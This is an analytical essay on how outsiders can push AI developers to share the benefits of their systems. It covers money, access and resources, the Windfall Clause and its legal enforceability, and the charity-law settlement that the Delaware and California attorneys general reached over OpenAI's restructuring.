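# How outsiders can make AI developers share the benefits of powerful systems

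## What can be shared, and what can make a company share it

Benefit-sharing in artificial intelligence means passing on money, access to AI systems, or resources such as computing power to people who do not own the company that built the systems. A few companies, known as developers and based mostly in the United States and China, train and own the most capable models. Almost everyone whose work or income the models may change is outside these companies. Shareholders can vote for a developer's directors, who decide what it charges and whom it serves. Outsiders, such as a health ministry in Nairobi or a newspaper whose articles were used as training data, have no such vote.

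Developers have still made promises to these outsiders. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all say they build AI for the benefit of humanity but have different legal forms. Google's parent Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic combines that form with a body called the long-term benefit trust. Lévesque concludes that the legal form makes little difference, because all three companies need enormous amounts of capital and settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. This conclusion is sweeping, but Anthropic's finances illustrate the pressure behind it. In the filing for its share offering, which Lévesque cites, the company disclosed an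 operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so a claim on its operating profit for those months would have yielded nothing.

### Money, access and resources

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort what outsiders might receive into three categories: the inputs to a model, the finished model, and the earnings from it. The report is about sharing between countries, but the same categories work for claims that citizens make on a company in their own country.

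Money is the most flexible of the three, since recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else. A developer could pay it out directly, or a government could tax AI profits and enlarge its foreign aid budget. A public fund could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. A government that taxes AI profits may, however, keep the money at home. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, as Dennis and colleagues point out. Recipients' own governments may also object to being bypassed if cash goes straight to individuals, but money sent through those governments may never reach them.

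Access, the ability to use a model, comes in several forms. People can use a finished application such as ChatGPT, build software that calls the model over the internet through an interface known as an API, or download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Price is one barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and the $240 a year came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the countries that the World Bank classes as low-income. A developer can also restrict a model to selected users, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. It can quickly cut off an API customer, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that open weights spread the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few incumbents, but that this does not settle whether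 a developer should release any particular model.

Resources are the things a country or company needs to build or adapt models itself: computing power, skilled engineers, data, and knowledge of training methods. Schemes for sharing computing power are the most developed. The United States set up the National AI Research Resource for academic researchers, and the European Union funds shared supercomputers through EuroHPC. These mostly serve people in rich countries. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) therefore recommends shared facilities that are explicitly required to serve developing countries, and contracts that stop the host from locking users in or extracting their data. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) borrows the term "Compute North" for the handful of countries that hold most advanced chips and have legal authority over them; other countries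 have to rent computing power.

Sharing one kind of benefit successfully does not guarantee the others. In the interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), law professor Kevin Frazier asked Sam Manning, a lead author of the GovAI report, whether engineers who could use the chips would suddenly appear if someone shipped a large stock of them to Uruguay. Manning agreed that the resources depend on one another, and added that a recipient would also need training data in its own language. Sharing access has a similar problem, because about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection.

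Money can buy the missing pieces only if somebody is willing to sell them, and American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to certain countries at any price. A country that lives on transfers from a foreign developer also has no say in what the developer builds. In a short summary of the GovAI report, published under the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis concede that sharing financial proceeds may do little for countries that want to take part in AI development themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* goes further and argues for spreading the benefits while the technology is still being developed, because payments after the fact may bring neither economic nor political inclusion. But sharing access and resources also creates dependence, since a state that plans its hospitals around a foreign model is worse off than before if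 the supplier withdraws it.

### The levers

An outside party that wants any of this needs leverage, meaning something it can withhold or impose that costs the developer something. The main levers are:

- Contract. The developer promises a share in advance, and whoever has standing (the legal right to bring that claim to court) can sue if it does not pay.
- Charity law. Where a charity controls a developer or owns part of it, public officials can block or reshape deals that would strip the charity of what it holds.
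- Ownership. A government or public fund holds shares, which bring dividends and sometimes votes.
- Tax. A government takes part of the developer's profits, sales or usage.
- Control of inputs. Those who supply land, electricity, chips or training material refuse to supply them or set conditions.
- Compulsory licences. A legal order lets others use a protected invention or work without the owner's consent, usually for a fee.
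- Government orders. A state tells a developer what to supply, to whom, or on what terms, and punishes refusal.
- International agreements. States promise one another a share of the benefits, typically in exchange for accepting common safety rules.

Control of inputs has already drawn concessions from developers, or at least coincided with them. Large models are trained and run in data centres, which need a site and a great deal of electricity. Local opposition disrupted at least 45 American data-centre projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch reported in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). On 3 November voters in many jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres. Two days later OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of its future campuses' electricity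 and the infrastructure that supplies it, to stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials, and to set local hiring goals.

OpenAI's announcement may not have been a response to the election. The company told Bass that it had been working on the announcement for months, and Anthropic had promised in February to cover the electricity price increases that its operations cause, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. Local pressure could still be the cause, because the disruption to projects also began well before the election. The communities obtained fairly modest benefits. Most of the promises keep a cost off residents' bills, and only the jobs and training give residents a share of the gains. The commitments cover campuses that OpenAI will own and operate itself, and they are voluntary unless legislators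 write them into law, as OpenAI has urged.

### When refusing costs more than sharing

The levers look very different from one another, but a single test applies to all of them. A developer that cares only about its own interests will share when

cost of sharing < (probability of the penalty × size of the penalty) + gain from sharing.

The cost of sharing includes payments, lost sales and any advantage to rivals. The probability is the developer's own estimate of how likely the outside party is to carry out its threat and make the penalty last. The size of the penalty is what the developer would lose after doing everything it can to limit the damage. The gain might be new customers, goodwill or the end of a lawsuit.

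Suppose, using invented figures, that a government demands $3 billion a year from a developer and threatens to ban it from a market that brings in $10 billion a year in profit. The developer sees a 40 per cent chance of a ban if it refuses, and expects $0.5 billion a year in extra public contracts if it pays. The expected loss from a ban is 0.4 × $10 billion, or $4 billion a year. With the contracts, paying is worth $4.5 billion, more than the $3 billion demanded, so the developer pays. It would do so whenever it put the chance of a ban above 25 per cent.

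The same developer might have a cheap outside option, something it can do instead of sharing. If it could still reach the same customers after a ban by going through a neighbouring country for an extra $2 billion a year, the ban would cost it $2 billion rather than $10 billion. The expected penalty would fall to $0.8 billion and the right-hand side to $1.3 billion, so the developer would refuse. A more convincing threat would not change this, because even a certain ban would bring the total to only $2.5 billion. The government would have to ask for less or close the route through the neighbour.

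The likelihood of a threatened penalty deserves as much suspicion as its size. A country that bans a model deprives its own hospitals and firms of it, and a developer that knows this will discount the threat. Uncertainty about the gain also discourages sharing. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) reports participants' view that holders of valuable data see little reason to share when the risks are immediate and the benefits are doubtful or go to somebody else. Where the gain alone exceeds the cost, outsiders don't need to intervene. For example, Dennis and colleagues observe that Netflix and Microsoft charge less in some countries than in others because it is profitable.

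The history of the obstetric forceps shows what happens when an inventor faces no penalty for withholding an invention. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the forceps in the early 1600s, and the instrument could save mothers and babies in difficult births. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) recount in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* how the family kept it secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Nobody else had seen the device, so nobody could penalise the family for withholding it. Their monopoly weakened after the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar instrument in 1723. But companies do not always behave as the test predicts. Volvo filed an open patent on the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959, and after some internal discussion let other manufacturers use it without paying royalties.

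### Whether anyone should force a share

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the broadest case for sharing, that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from transformative technologies. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument comes partly from inside the industry. Part of their argument is about fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country, and the spread of technology strongly influences such gaps. Critics can agree that this is unfair but deny that a company that did not cause it has a duty to fix it.

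The argument from public contributions is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what developers themselves took. They rely on centuries of published science, on schools and power grids, and on text that millions of people wrote. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, adds publicly funded research and tax incentives. Developers can reply that they already pay for much of this through wages, taxes and purchases. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that those payments reach everyone who contributed, such as miners and teachers in distant countries. Since nobody can measure each person's contribution, they treat a benefit for all as the best practical approximation of repaying contributors. This seems enough to establish that developers owe something, but not how much.

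Political stability is another reason to share the benefits. Dennis and colleagues warn that if AI displaces many workers while the returns go to the owners of capital, politics could polarise and people could turn against the technology itself. In the United States, the wealthiest 1 per cent of households already held 32.5 per cent of net worth in the second quarter of 2026. *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion article in The Business Times, cites this figure alongside the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. But the article also attributes that victory partly to the war in Iran and corruption, so the vote is weak evidence that people want a share of AI profits in particular. The demand does come from both ends of American politics. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to redistribute AI wealth, and in June President Trump spoke of "giving back something to the public",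 as Prospect reports.

One objection to these measures is that they could discourage investment. Investors fund developers years before any profit arrives, and they will put in less if they expect a government to seize part of a success. How much less depends on what the government takes and when. If it claims only returns far above what investors had hoped for, and they trust it not to take more, few should be deterred. Taking chips or engineers away from the leading developers has a more direct drawback, since it could delay advances in medicine or science that would have helped the recipients too.

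Defenders of property rights object to forcing developers to share. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that nobody may force people to pay for others' efforts merely because they benefited from them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers do more than receive public knowledge, because they gather it on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. They also allow, in a footnote, that a duty to contribute could exist even where enforcing it would be wrong. Their argument therefore counts against a developer's claim to keep everything, but anyone who wants to compel sharing still has to show why a state may enforce this duty when it may not enforce many others.

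Forcing companies to share may also be unnecessary. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's free Llama models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using leading models was falling. But markets have spread access much faster than ownership or computing power, so this objection applies mainly to access.

The most serious objection to sharing access and resources is probably that it could spread harmful capabilities. A model that helps a hospital may also help someone attack its computers or design a biological weapon, and more developers competing at the frontier may cut corners on safety testing. Dennis and colleagues accept that such harms could outweigh the international benefits. They suggest providing access through interfaces that limit what users can do, and having cloud companies check what customers run on shared computers. Sharing money carries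 much less of this risk, although a recipient with enough of it can buy chips.

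## The Windfall Clause: a contract signed before the profits arrive

A developer can sign a contract today that obliges it to share money it may earn decades from now. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a GovAI report that OpenAI helped to fund, proposed such a contract for profits larger than any company has ever made. If AI brought the developer a "windfall" (annual profits of roughly 1 per cent or more of the world's economic output), it would have to give away a rising share. The money would go to a body called the distributor, which would spend it for the benefit of people around the world. A shorter paper, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), specifies that the contract should be in force before any single company has a serious prospect of earning a windfall.

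Nobody can force a developer to sign a Windfall Clause. Outsiders can offer the developer goodwill for signing, and somebody can sue if it later refuses to pay.

### What a developer would owe

The payment depends on the developer's pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the combined output of all countries. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the brackets below as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. The two right-hand columns show the payment calculation for a developer whose profit equals 2 per cent of GWP.

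| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on that slice | Profit in the slice (% of GWP) | Payment (% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1 to 10% | 20% | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 10 to 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.0 | 0.209 |

A developer whose profit equalled 2 per cent of gross world product (GWP) would pay 0.209 per cent of GWP, or a little over 10 per cent of its profit. In a world economy of $100 trillion, a round figure somewhat below today's, it would earn $2 trillion and give away $209 billion, while a company with less than $100 billion in profit would owe nothing. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 per cent of GWP, and Saudi Aramco was the only company above 0.1 per cent.

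Because the total owed rises smoothly, a developer always keeps at least half of each extra dollar, so it has little reason to hold its profits down. The 1 per cent bracket also has a legal purpose, because a developer that has made small payments for years will struggle to convince a judge that it never meant to be bound by the contract.

### Why a developer might sign early

The promise costs little while a windfall looks unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, which would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting those payments to 2019 and multiplying by the 1 per cent chance, they arrive at an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million in the same dollars. Their formula discounts future payments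 slightly more than their stated rate of 10 per cent would. The usual method gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a company that hopes to earn trillions.

The low expected cost also matters legally. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interests and courts accept charitable gifts only of a reasonable size. To judge what is reasonable, the courts look to the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10 per cent of taxable income, which a Windfall Clause payment could exceed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the directors by the expected cost on the day they signed. They compare this to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for running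 a company of that size, but nobody could have predicted that sum when Facebook granted them.

Signing might make it easier for the developer to hire researchers who care how their employer behaves. The report cites a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 per cent lower wages than companies with a poor one, although other differences between them could explain part of the gap. Governments might also be slower to tax or seize a company that has promised to share. In 1946, Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, offered the colonial government of the Belgian Congo a large cheque for social welfare, apparently because it was worried about criticism and nationalisation. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

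All these gains depend on people believing the promise, and a promise that costs the company almost nothing is weak evidence of good intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues concede a similar point. Directors should be reluctant to sign away profits they expect to make, so a signature suggests that the company does not expect a windfall soon.

Waiting until a windfall is likely would make the promise more impressive, but few developers would then make it. If the payments of $488 billion started after ten years instead of 41, and the chance of owing them were 10 per cent, the same formula would put the expected cost at about $170 billion. So a developer will probably sign early or not at all, and if it signs early, it will have hired the staff and gained most of the goodwill long before it has to pay. When the payments come due, the gain from sharing will be mostly in the past and the cost will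 have grown to hundreds of billions of dollars, so under the test from the opening section, only the penalty for refusing can still make the developer pay.

### Would a clause make competition safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) suggests another reason to sign, that the clause could stop developers from cutting corners on safety to beat one another. The paper builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. In this model, each firm has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster.

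Every firm gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

Suppose the firms know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap *g*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *g*, so winning is worth less than *s* − *g* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the firms. The runner-up therefore stays behind if *s* is at most *g*/*e*, and the leader chooses *s* = *g*/*e*, or full safety if the gap is at least *e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

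Now the firms agree that the winner will donate a share *p* of the prize. Let *d* be how bad they consider the donation compared with keeping the money, on the same scale as enmity. Since the losers value the donation as much as the winner does, losing becomes less painful, and the enmity that drives the race falls to

*e* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *pd*).

If the firms pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Both firms' expected payoffs rise, the leader's from 0.40 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47, because the prize's higher chance of surviving outweighs the smaller share.

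The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives money away alone. In the baseline case, where two firms with an enmity of 0.5 decide before they know who is ahead, the chance of disaster without a clause is about 23 per cent. Pledging the whole prize eliminates that risk, and the firms benefit as long as *d*, which measures how much they dislike the donation, is no higher than about 0.4. They will accept a higher *d* when there are more competitors or when capabilities are closer together, because those races are more dangerous without a clause.

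Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, and therefore call the clause highly credible. Their equations support this less than the paper suggests. A leader whose gap is at least *e* would choose full safety anyway, so the clause costs it money and brings it nothing. This happens in about 56 per cent of races in the baseline case, and the firm that wants to leave is the one about to win. The model also stops when a firm wins, so it cannot show whether the winner would pay.

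The effect on safety depends on who controls the donations. Larks argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the winning company's managers and so give them a reason to move faster. The model rules this out by assuming that winners and losers value the donations equally. That assumption is plausible if an independent distributor spends the money, but much less so if the winning chief executive can choose where $209 billion goes.

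### Taking the winner to court

In the basic design, only the distributor has standing to sue, because members of the public are not parties to the contract. American courts would probably treat the promise as binding. Under a widely used summary of American contract law, a pledge to a charity is enforceable even if the charity did nothing in reliance on it. California and New York require some reliance, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would be enough. They also expect that a shareholder who tried to block the payments would fail, because Delaware judges are very reluctant to take away an innocent recipient's contractual rights.

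In the simplest dispute, a developer would report $2 trillion in profits and refuse to hand over the $209 billion it owed, and the distributor could sue for the money. But courts award damages to compensate the injured party, so a developer that lost would generally pay what it already owed plus legal costs. If it thought it had a 20 per cent chance of winning, it could expect refusing to save it about $42 billion on average, before legal fees and harm to its reputation.

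A developer could also break the contract earlier, for instance by selling its most promising technology before any windfall arrived. A court would then have to value payments that might never have come due. English judges do this by estimating the chance that the claimant would have received the money, and they ignore chances that are merely speculative. The distributor would need to persuade a judge that the technology was about to earn more than 1 per cent of the world's output, with most of the evidence in the developer's hands. If the true chance was 50 per cent and the judge estimated it at 1 per cent, the award would cover a fiftieth of the loss.

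The distributor could instead ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. English courts grant these orders at their discretion and usually refuse if damages would be adequate, as a judge may well find when the promise was to pay money. They also refuse if the claimant gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the defendant break a contract with an innocent third party. Selling the technology to a buyer who knew nothing of the clause would therefore break the promise and block an order to enforce it. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a legal research project that its author shelved in 2023, treats the lack of remedies as the clause's most serious weakness and warns that it could make the agreement practically unenforceable.

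A developer might also try to move the profits to an affiliate that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide, so shifting profits between countries, a common way to avoid tax, would not help. The developer also could not legally pay out all its money as dividends first, because American companies may pay dividends only out of what remains after their debts.

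They also argue that selling the technology to an outside company would be pointless as a way to avoid the clause. The price would count as profit under the clause, and no sensible developer would sell the technology for less than it was worth. This assumes that everybody recognises the technology's value and that the owners actually give it up.

Suppose the main shareholders of developer A privately expect one of its divisions to earn a windfall soon. A sells the division to company B, which has not signed the clause, in exchange for B's shares, then gives those shares to its own shareholders. If the market values the division at $800 billion, and A counts all of that as profit in a $100 trillion economy, A owes $7 billion. Its shareholders now own a large part of a company that may earn $2 trillion a year and owe nothing under the clause. The distributor could call this bad faith, but would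 have to prove what A knew.

A company with windfall profits might be rich enough to escape even a well-drafted contract. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2020 critique that O'Keefe later posted online (Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Jan Leike: On the windfall clause*). Leike imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profit, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for a single year. If the clause's drafters had spent $10 million, the company could outspend them a million to one. He could find no legal battle close to that lopsided. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one.

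Leike said he had made the numbers up, and the $10 trillion is too high for the brackets above. In a $100 trillion economy, a company with that profit would owe about $2.3 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. Leike also compared the cost of drafting the contract with the cost of fighting over it, but as the researcher Richard Ngo pointed out, the people who stand to receive the money have just as much reason to spend heavily in court, if they can raise the funds. Extra spending on lawyers probably also helps less and less, since judges still have to decide on the evidence. Leike's stronger point is that the developer's lawyers can search for loopholes for years after the drafters have finished.

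### Drafting a stronger clause

Cullen O'Keefe replied that much depends on who the company's opponent is. If millions of people each had a small claim, few would find it worth suing, and they would be hard to organise. A single named recipient with the right to the whole payment would have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake and could plan its case years ahead. It would still need money before it won, so O'Keefe would make the developer pay the legal fees of anyone trying to enforce the clause. He would also borrow conditions that lenders impose on companies, such as rules about accounting and where they are based. The 2020 report suggested giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer in litigation.

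Good-faith terms are meant to close loopholes that nobody foresees. American contract law includes a general duty to perform a contract in good faith, but English courts rarely read one into a contract and have often interpreted written ones narrowly. Lower courts have recently read such terms more broadly, holding that they require the parties to be honest and faithful to their common purpose. But the Court of Appeal had considered the question only once in the decade before the English analysis, and it limited the duty to two specific parts of the contract.

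*England & Wales & Windfalls* therefore recommends stating the agreement's purpose at the start, then adding a general duty of good faith and specific duties for events such as a sale of technology. It also recommends forbidding particular evasions. One suggested term would require the developer to give notice before transferring intellectual property in exchange for shares. In the example above, A would have had to warn the distributor, which could have asked a court to stop the sale. Such a term looks more useful than a broad appeal to good faith, because the distributor would not have to prove what anyone intended. But a developer may not accept many restrictions on how it runs its business in return for goodwill alone.

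If many developers signed, competition law might also become a problem. British law prohibits competitors from coordinating in ways that distort trade, and even a public announcement can count as coordination if it reveals to rivals how a company will behave. According to the English analysis, applying this law to the Windfall Clause would be a stretch, but if it did apply, the agreements would be void and the companies could be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Signatories who followed the analysis's advice not to publicise the clause loudly or urge others to join would lose much of the goodwill that made signing attractive. The advice is also hard to reconcile with the design that Bova and colleagues propose, in which each developer's promise depends on all its competitors making the same one.

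### What has taken its place

No leading developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest thing to one was OpenAI's former cap on returns, which limited its first investors to a hundred times their investment. OpenAI adopted the cap before the 2020 report came out.

Recent proposals rely less on a promise to pay later, and some would give outsiders shares in advance, as with Anthropic's pledge of shares or a public fund that invests in AI companies. Shares would solve several of the problems above. In the example of A and B, a recipient that owned part of A would have received B's shares along with A's other shareholders, without having to prove that anybody acted in bad faith. O'Keefe and colleagues had already suggested bonds that turn into shares only once the company earns a windfall. They worried that full ownership from the start would cost developers more, because the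 transfer is certain and immediate, and that directors would resist a fund trying to buy a large voting stake.

Others would tax developers, which doesn't require them to sign anything. O'Keefe and colleagues never meant the clause to replace taxation, and would let a well-designed global tax take its place. In 2020, however, they considered such a tax politically infeasible.

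## OpenAI's charity and the two attorneys general

Unlike a Windfall Clause, OpenAI's promise to benefit humanity did not require a developer to sign a new contract, because a charity made the promise. American law commits a charity's property to its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can go to court if the charity uses that property for something else. In 2024 and 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used this power when OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company. They kept the charity in formal control, and the charity received shares worth about $130 billion. In return, they let OpenAI abolish a cap on investors' profits that could eventually have brought the charity far more.

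### A charity with a company inside it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. When it applied for tax exemption in 2016, it said it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance* describes the application, in which OpenAI also said it would make its research freely available and had no plans to develop commercial products. A charity may change such plans if it reports the change, but its assets must still serve its mission.

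In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money to train models. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*.

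Under the cap, the nonprofit stood to receive a fortune in the distant future and very little before then. Its annual spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), presumably because most of the work had moved to the subsidiary. At the start of 2025, the nonprofit controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups but had about $14 million on hand.

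By then investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit on profits. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which would become debt unless the company converted to a more traditional structure. OpenAI planned to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it.

### What the attorneys general could threaten

In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a charity exists to serve. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). So Kathy Jennings, elected in a state of about one million people, legally represented everyone in the world. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because his office supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

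Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the plan. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025) reported in January that Bonta had asked OpenAI how it intended to move assets out of the charity. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), said in September in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The attorneys general announced on 28 October that they would not object to the revised plan.

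OpenAI had strong reasons to settle. A lawsuit could have delayed or blocked the conversion, and investors might then have demanded $26.6 billion back, by the count in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Another $22.5 billion from the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank was still to come. OpenAI executives told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, although Altman later said he had assured Bonta that it would not. Moving would not have ended Delaware's authority, which came from OpenAI's incorporation there.

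But California also had something to lose. The agreement Bonta's office signed (California Attorney General, 2025) begins by listing what OpenAI does for the state, including thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic impact. It also commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters there, subject to its directors' other duties. Those benefits matter to California's voters, who can remove Bonta from office, but they hardly matter to the rest of humanity.

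### What they obtained

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares in the new company, OpenAI Group, that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's consent to change its mission or sell its main assets. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker rights for its special shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not an automatic veto.

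The safety commitments are more specific. When OpenAI Group's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

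The Foundation also obtained unusually broad access to OpenAI's technology. The company must provide, free of charge, the models, research and staff that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could, for example, ask to use a model in a malaria programme. A health ministry would have no right to the same access and would have to persuade the Foundation's board. The Foundation's access must also preserve the value of OpenAI's research and intellectual property, so the Foundation would struggle to justify publishing a leading model's weights.

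The commitments contain the least detail about money. The Foundation received 26 per cent of the company and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company does extremely well. Bonta's agreement relies on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. Neither he nor Jennings announced a minimum that the Foundation must give away each year, or a rule about which countries should benefit.

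Either side can take disputes over the California agreement to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. Senior company staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

### The cap compared with the shares

Whether the Foundation received a fair price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table below compares a moderate outcome with an enormous one, on these assumptions:

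- OpenAI pays out all the value it ever creates for its owners as a single sum, in today's money and free of tax.
- Under the old arrangement, investors and employees would have taken the first $1 trillion between them, and the nonprofit everything after that.
- Under the new arrangement, the Foundation keeps exactly 26 per cent and receives nothing from the warrant.
- OpenAI is equally successful under both.

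| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The moderate outcome lies between two 2026 valuations of OpenAI given in SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*: $852 billion in March and $1.25 trillion in November. The enormous one comes from Obsolete, which used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI would be worth. On these assumptions, the nonprofit gets more from its shares than it would have under the cap until OpenAI's total value reaches about $1.35 trillion. Above that, it would have kept all of every extra dollar under the cap, and now keeps 26 cents.

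The $1 trillion limit is a guess and is probably too high. By Obsolete's account, Microsoft would have received less than 1 per cent of the $30.9 trillion, which puts its limit below $309 billion. If the limits of all investors and employees totalled only $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received $700 billion in the moderate outcome. It would then have received more under the cap than from a 26 per cent stake at any total above about $405 billion, and OpenAI was already worth about $500 billion when it restructured. New shares could also shrink the Foundation's stake. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and if the $852 billion valuation included that money, a 26 per cent stake would have fallen to about 22 per cent unless the Foundation received more shares.

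The warrant narrows the gap by an unknown amount. OpenAI promises the Foundation "significant additional equity" if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years, but gives no figure. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at about $5 trillion. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could then receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But the warrant would have to raise the Foundation's stake to about 97 per cent to match the cap in the enormous outcome above.

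Before the settlement, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI also needed, ended up with a stake worth $135 billion, slightly more than the stake of the charity that had controlled the company.

The best argument for the exchange is that the Foundation might never have received anything under the cap. Shares already have a value, and the Foundation can use them long before OpenAI earns trillions. OpenAI also argued, in a May 2025 letter to Bonta obtained by Obsolete, that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. But the settlement kept the nonprofit in charge, so this complaint does little to explain why the cap had to be removed. The economist Luigi Zingales argued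 that a limit of 100 times the original investment hardly constrains fundraising.

The investors of late 2024 insisted on removing the cap, which suggests that they saw some chance of reaching it. But even if the cap was slowing OpenAI down, the Foundation would gain from its removal in a scenario where OpenAI became enormously valuable only if the company ended up worth almost four times what it would have been worth with the cap.

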